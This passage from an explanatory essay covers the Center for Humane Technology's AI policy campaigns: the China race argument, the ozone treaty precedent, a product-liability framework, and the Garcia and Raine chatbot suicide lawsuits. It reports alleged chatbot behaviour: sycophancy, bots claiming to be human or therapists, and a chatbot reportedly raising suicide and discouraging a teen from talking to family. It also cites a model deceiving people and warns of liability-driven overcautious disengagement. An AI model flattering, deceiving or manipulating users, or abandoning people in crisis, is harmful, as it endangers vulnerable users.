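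The plan is weakest at the step from public demand to law. Most voters may favor a rule without letting it decide their vote, while the companies it would affect can afford to lobby against it every week. CHT has three answers. The first is to look beyond Congress to states, which can pass laws, and courts, which can award damages, although the first major jury verdicts over social media's harms came only in 2026. The second is to wait for an opening, with a policy team that CHT says stands ready to "move quickly when the political moment ripens". The third comes from Harris, who told the podcast Making Sense that campaigners must affect "the actual incentives and institutions in the world", which suggests that he too thought awareness was not enough.

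CHT's most distinctive answer is to act early. Harris and Raskin wanted to act before entanglement set in, and Barcay argued, according to RNZ, that design choices made now will shape AI for generations. But acting early makes it harder to create demand. As the British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980, people can easily change a technology while it is new but can't foresee its effects, and by the time they see the effects, change is expensive. CHT uses demonstrations to try to get around this problem by showing people a harm before it becomes widespread. The demonstrations will probably work better for flattering chatbots, which anyone can try, than for a loss of control over AI.

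### Would restraint help China?

Hammond's first policy recommendation was to do "whatever it takes" to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI, including by controlling advanced chips. He feared that a Chinese lead would spread surveillance technology with no respect for civil liberties. Barcay took this seriously, saying that AI might favor highly centralized governments and that democracies' success in the twentieth century might have depended on industrial technology.

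Raskin answered the argument for racing. He said that engineers have to understand flight better to build a more powerful aircraft, but they can build a more powerful AI without understanding how it works. He argued that winning a race to something nobody can control would be no victory, so countries should compete to strengthen their societies. Hammond replied that the largest models had become easier to control, and Raskin pointed out that one of OpenAI's newer models deceived people more than earlier ones had.

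The argument about China depends largely on this disagreement about control. Suppose a country gains 10 points by leading in AI and loses 10 by falling behind. Every country would lose 100 in a disaster, with a chance of 20% if one country races and 25% if two do. If its rival holds back, a country that races gains 10 points but expects to lose 20 to disaster, so it should hold back too. If its rival races, joining in adds only 5 points of expected loss and avoids the 10-point loss from falling behind, so it should race. Each country does best by copying the other, so both could decide to stop if the danger were common knowledge and monitoring were reliable.

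If the chances of disaster are cut to 5% and 10%, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. Harris's claim that clarity makes coordination rational holds in the first case but fails in this one. Raskin said the fear of everyone losing has to outgrow the fear of losing to a rival, which in effect means governments must believe the risk is high. Hammond thought control was manageable, so he had less reason to believe the risk was high.

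The objection also matters less for consumer products, because a country loses little military power by stopping chatbots from flattering children. China's internet regulator itself proposed rules for humanlike chatbots in December 2025, including a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

### The ozone precedent

In the TED talk, Harris distinguished "inevitable" from "difficult" and gave examples of countries stopping something that had looked inevitable. Two of his examples are weak. The 1963 test-ban treaty moved American and Soviet nuclear tests underground, but France and China went on testing in the air. The United States and China have no treaty against gene-edited babies, and a Chinese scientist announced the first ones in 2018. China later jailed him.

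His best example was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators that were destroying the ozone layer. Its history follows Barcay's four links closely. Chemists explained the danger in 1974, American shoppers bought fewer aerosol sprays, and some manufacturers dropped CFCs. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, years before any global agreement. DuPont, the largest producer, later supported international limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes.

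The treaty also dealt with rivals who might exploit another country's restraint. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so those that refused to join would lose customers, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Something similar is conceivable for AI while few countries can make the most advanced chips, and Hammond agreed that the builders of the most powerful systems were few enough to coordinate.

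But CFCs were a small business with replacements on the way, and no country expected to gain world dominance by making more of them. AI has uses in almost every industry and in war, and there is no harmless substitute for a military advantage. Harris conceded that AI is a much harder problem.

Cheating is also harder to detect with AI than with CFCs. When emissions of a banned CFC rose again in the 2010s, scientists noticed it in air samples and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Training a model leaves no such trace in the air, but it takes many chips and a lot of electricity. Harris's interview on the podcast Pivot included a comparison of advanced chips to uranium and covered Lucid Computing, a company building systems to monitor data centers for a future treaty. Such monitoring could limit who trains the largest models, but it could not recall a model already published for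 anyone to copy.

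## What the Center campaigned for under Barcay

Product liability was CHT's most developed AI policy in these years and its most direct way to change companies' incentives. Camille Carlton, CHT's policy director, was its main public voice on the subject, and Pete Furlong worked with her on policy.

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) set out its campaign goals most fully in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*. The paper is undated, but it borrows definitions from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, so CHT probably drafted it between those dates.

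### How liability would work

Under product liability law, a person hurt by a defective product can often win without proving that the maker was careless, while a claim over a bad service usually requires that proof. Products are typically physical objects, such as cars and water heaters. Courts have mostly refused to treat words and ideas as products, so a reader harmed by following a book's advice generally can't bring a product liability claim against the publisher. Chatbots are hard to classify because a company designs and sells the software, but its output is words.

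CHT wanted Congress to settle the question by declaring "inherently dangerous" AI a product and its developer a manufacturer. An injured person could then win in either of two ways. One is to show that the developer gave inadequate warnings about a danger it could have known about. The other is to show a design defect, meaning that when the developer released the product, the likelihood and seriousness of the harm outweighed the cost of a safer design. In symbols, the design is unsafe if

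P × L > B + U

where P is the probability of the harm, L is how bad it is, B is the burden of designing the product differently and U is the usefulness lost by doing so. The developer would also have to deal with dangers it should have discovered after release, by updating or recalling the product.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could change a company's decision. Suppose a company designs a chatbot to ask another question whenever a teenager tries to end a conversation. Removing this feature would prevent eight serious injuries a year, each doing $5 million of harm. It would cost the company $20 million a year in lost business but wouldn't make the chatbot less useful. The feature fails the test because it does $40 million of preventable harm a year and removing it would cost $20 million.

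But the company pays damages only when families sue and win, or settle. If that happens in 30% of cases, it expects to pay 8 × 0.3 × $5 million = $12 million a year, and keeping the feature is cheaper. At 50% the two options cost the same, and at 60% it expects to pay $24 million, so removing the feature is cheaper. A company can therefore make money from a product that a court would call defective, and a law that makes such cases easier to win can lead it to remove the feature. Punitive damages and bad publicity also make keeping the feature more expensive.

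CHT also proposed some protection for companies. To qualify, a developer would have to test its system at least as strictly as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends, reduce the risks as far as possible, and publish an "AI Data Sheet" modeled on the safety sheets that come with hazardous chemicals. Courts would then presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This is a good way to encourage testing and disclosure, but it could weaken the incentive to fix problems. If the presumption cut the families' success rate from 60% to 40%, the company in the example would expect to pay $16 million and would keep the feature. The effect would depend largely on how strictly courts read "as far as possible".

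More surprisingly, the proposal might not have covered a companion chatbot built on a less capable model, even though CHT's first major case was about a companion chatbot. CHT limited the proposal to very capable general-purpose models and a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, medical devices and elections. The list does not include companionship.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations. Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*. The conversations became romantic and sometimes sexual. He withdrew from his family and left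 his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and thought social media was the problem.

Garcia objected to what the characters wrote and to how the company had built the app. She alleged that the app did not verify users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. The characters stuttered and wrote "uhm", many insisted that they were real people, and some posed as licensed therapists.

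According to its *Litigation Case Study* on Character.AI, CHT worked as an expert consultant to Garcia's legal team, which included Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project. CHT was not a party to the case and did not represent Garcia. CHT's staff explained the technology to the lawyers, researched the app's design and similar chatbots, and helped shape the argument that competition had led the company to neglect safety. They also helped publicize the case, which had received more than 150 media mentions by June 2025.

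The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit. In May 2025 she allowed most of the claims to proceed. A judge deciding such a request assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so her ruling did not establish what had happened to Sewell. To decide whether Character.AI was a product, she drew on an earlier Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The court there had treated the app as a product because the man's complaint was about its design, not any ideas it expressed. Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the missing age check.

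The judge also accepted the failure-to-warn claim, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. The judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the company's conduct was directed at Sewell and his mother had not witnessed it.

The judge kept the founders in the case, giving Garcia time to gather evidence on whether the court had jurisdiction over them and letting them contest jurisdiction again later. The Center for Humane Technology overstated this part of the ruling when it wrote that she "pierced the corporate veil." The Center was right that the product ruling mattered, though a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

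In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle with other families, as Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The families avoided years of litigation, but no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

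### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. They also allege that it brought up suicide six times as often as he did, discouraged him from talking to his family, and kept the conversation going while OpenAI's systems flagged more and more of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

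The Center for Humane Technology's (CHT) *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI presents the parents' unproven allegations as fact. CHT advised the lawyers on launching the case and did much to publicize it. When the Tech Justice Law Project announced the suit, Carlton called Adam's death "the inevitable outcome of an industry focused on market dominance above all else." "Inevitable" is too strong, because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT and very few of them died. The case mattered to CHT's broader argument because ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool, whereas Character.AI sells companionship. If the allegations are true, the competition for affection that worried Barcay had spread well beyond companion apps.

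As of late 2026 the case had not reached trial. It is listed in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a February order combining similar suits from several counties. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, the suits all allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was defective. In August a judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. That is an early step, so a verdict could be a long way off.

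State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and eight state attorneys general filed complaints on a single day in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false promises about safety. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent. Barcay had made a very similar argument a year earlier.

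### From the courts to Congress

Lawsuits can take years and each settles only one dispute, so CHT also wanted legislation. On 29 September 2025, Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which the website AI Standard of Care describes as the first federal bill to classify AI systems explicitly as products. The bill would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. Companies could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could keep stronger laws.

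The bill shares the central idea of CHT's framework, but CHT's proposal may not have shaped it, since legal scholars had been suggesting the same thing. The bill is broader than the framework because it isn't limited to the most dangerous systems. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, as the Kids Online Safety Act did two years earlier.

In November 2025 CHT published a separate framework on human-like AI, the kind of design at issue in both lawsuits. The separate treatment makes sense because a chatbot can present itself as a person without being powerful enough to count as "inherently dangerous". A legislature can also ban some features directly. Enforcing a rule that a chatbot may not claim to be human is much easier than proving years later that such a claim injured somebody.

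The next month, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and asked for a proposal for a single national standard. CHT opposed the order. It could not cancel any state law by itself, but Congress could. That mattered greatly to CHT because the suits by Garcia, the Raines and the attorneys general all rest on state law, and a broad federal statute might end such suits without putting anything in their place.

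The Center for Humane Technology did not object to national rules as such. In its framework, it had complained that liability standards vary from state to state and asked Congress for a uniform one. This was reasonably consistent, since a federal law that makes companies liable is very different from one that only stops states from doing so. But the request weakened any argument that having fifty sets of rules is good in itself.

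### Could liability make chatbots less helpful?

Jess Miers, a law professor, and Ray Yeh argue that liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. If a company can lose a lawsuit over what its chatbot told a suicidal person, its safest course is to end the conversation as soon as the subject comes up. Someone willing to confide in a machine but not in a person would then get a hotline number and no further reply.

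This is a serious objection, because a harmful conversation leaves a transcript that lawyers can read to a jury, while cutting a person off too early leaves almost no evidence. One of the Center for Humane Technology's complaints about Adam Raine's case is that ChatGPT "did not disengage", and companies might well take that as advice to disengage.

CHT's framework partly addresses this problem. In judging a design, a jury would consider any new harms that the safer alternative might have caused, so a company could defend a chatbot that kept talking by showing that abrupt endings are dangerous. That defense works in theory, but a cautious company will still worry more about the lawsuits it can foresee. Courts could reduce the problem by focusing on what a chatbot does while it keeps talking. A company should be liable if its chatbot urges a teenager to keep a secret from his parents, but not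 if it urges him to tell them, even though both responses continue the conversation.

### Speech and innovation

Free speech is a harder legal problem. The companies argued in the Garcia case that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. Judge Conway agreed that the companies could assert their users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She asked whether it expresses anything, and cited an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a person makes an expressive choice when an AI system makes the decision. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis "cursory" and notes that courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades.

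FIRE is right that engineers shape a chatbot's personality on purpose and that people learn things from its answers. Conway's distinction between the app and its words is a better reply than her doubts about whether a chatbot's output is speech, because a law requiring an age check doesn't punish anybody for an idea. But the distinction is weakest for sycophancy, the harm Barcay worried about most, because a chatbot flatters people in words. A company could say that the flattery is part of its message, while a plaintiff could say it is a defect in the training. Conway treated stuttering and other human mannerisms as design, which suggests that flattery could count as design too, but no higher court has decided this.

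Companies can also argue that users cause the harm. But according to an article in Lawfare, some courts have let product claims against social media platforms proceed, including claims that a platform left out safety features, even though the harm depended partly on users' behavior.

The other common objection is that liability will hold back a useful technology. Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's could give plaintiffs false hope, or that their lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry." The lawyers had not done so by October 2026, when OpenAI was introducing a new system of AI agents in ChatGPT while the states were suing it. The costs of liability could still grow, and they would hurt small developers that can't afford a legal department the most.

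CHT replied that clear rules are better for business than years of contradictory rulings, and that liability would create a market for safety tools. Its framework would exempt small businesses that use AI systems, but not small developers. Others argue that liability is premature because experts still disagree about AI's risks. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that liability is especially useful when people disagree, because nobody has to settle the argument in advance. A company that expects its product to be safe expects to pay little. Liability works well for injuries to individuals, but much less well for a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for.

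### After Barcay

The first big test of this approach came from social media, seven weeks after Barcay stepped down. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman, known in court by her initials, K.G.M., who said that Meta and Google had designed their platforms to be addictive and damaged her mental health. That is a trivial sum for either company, but hers was the first of several test cases. The Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* reports nearly 3,000 related cases. If every plaintiff won as much, the total would be about $18 billion. Many will lose or settle for less, but a company can't ignore a risk of that size, which is the effect CHT wanted. In August, Meta also settled with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of its platforms.

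CHT had been criticizing addictive design since 2018 but did not bring any of these cases. The verdict shows that jurors can accept an argument about design, which makes similar claims against chatbot companies look more plausible. It doesn't resolve the scientific dispute about teenagers' mental health, because a jury decides only whether a product harmed one person.

CHT issued a new policy roadmap in 2026, after Guirado took over from Barcay. Carlton has since moved up to the broader role of senior director of strategy and impact, according to the Center for Humane Technology's profile *Camille Carlton*.

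As executive director, Barcay was responsible for CHT's priorities and budget during most of this work, and he argued publicly for changing companies' incentives, including through liability. But Carlton and her policy colleagues did the detailed work at CHT, and Jain and her fellow lawyers argued the two lawsuits, so Barcay's position doesn't mean he wrote the liability framework or developed the legal theories in the cases. CHT may even have begun drafting the framework before he arrived.
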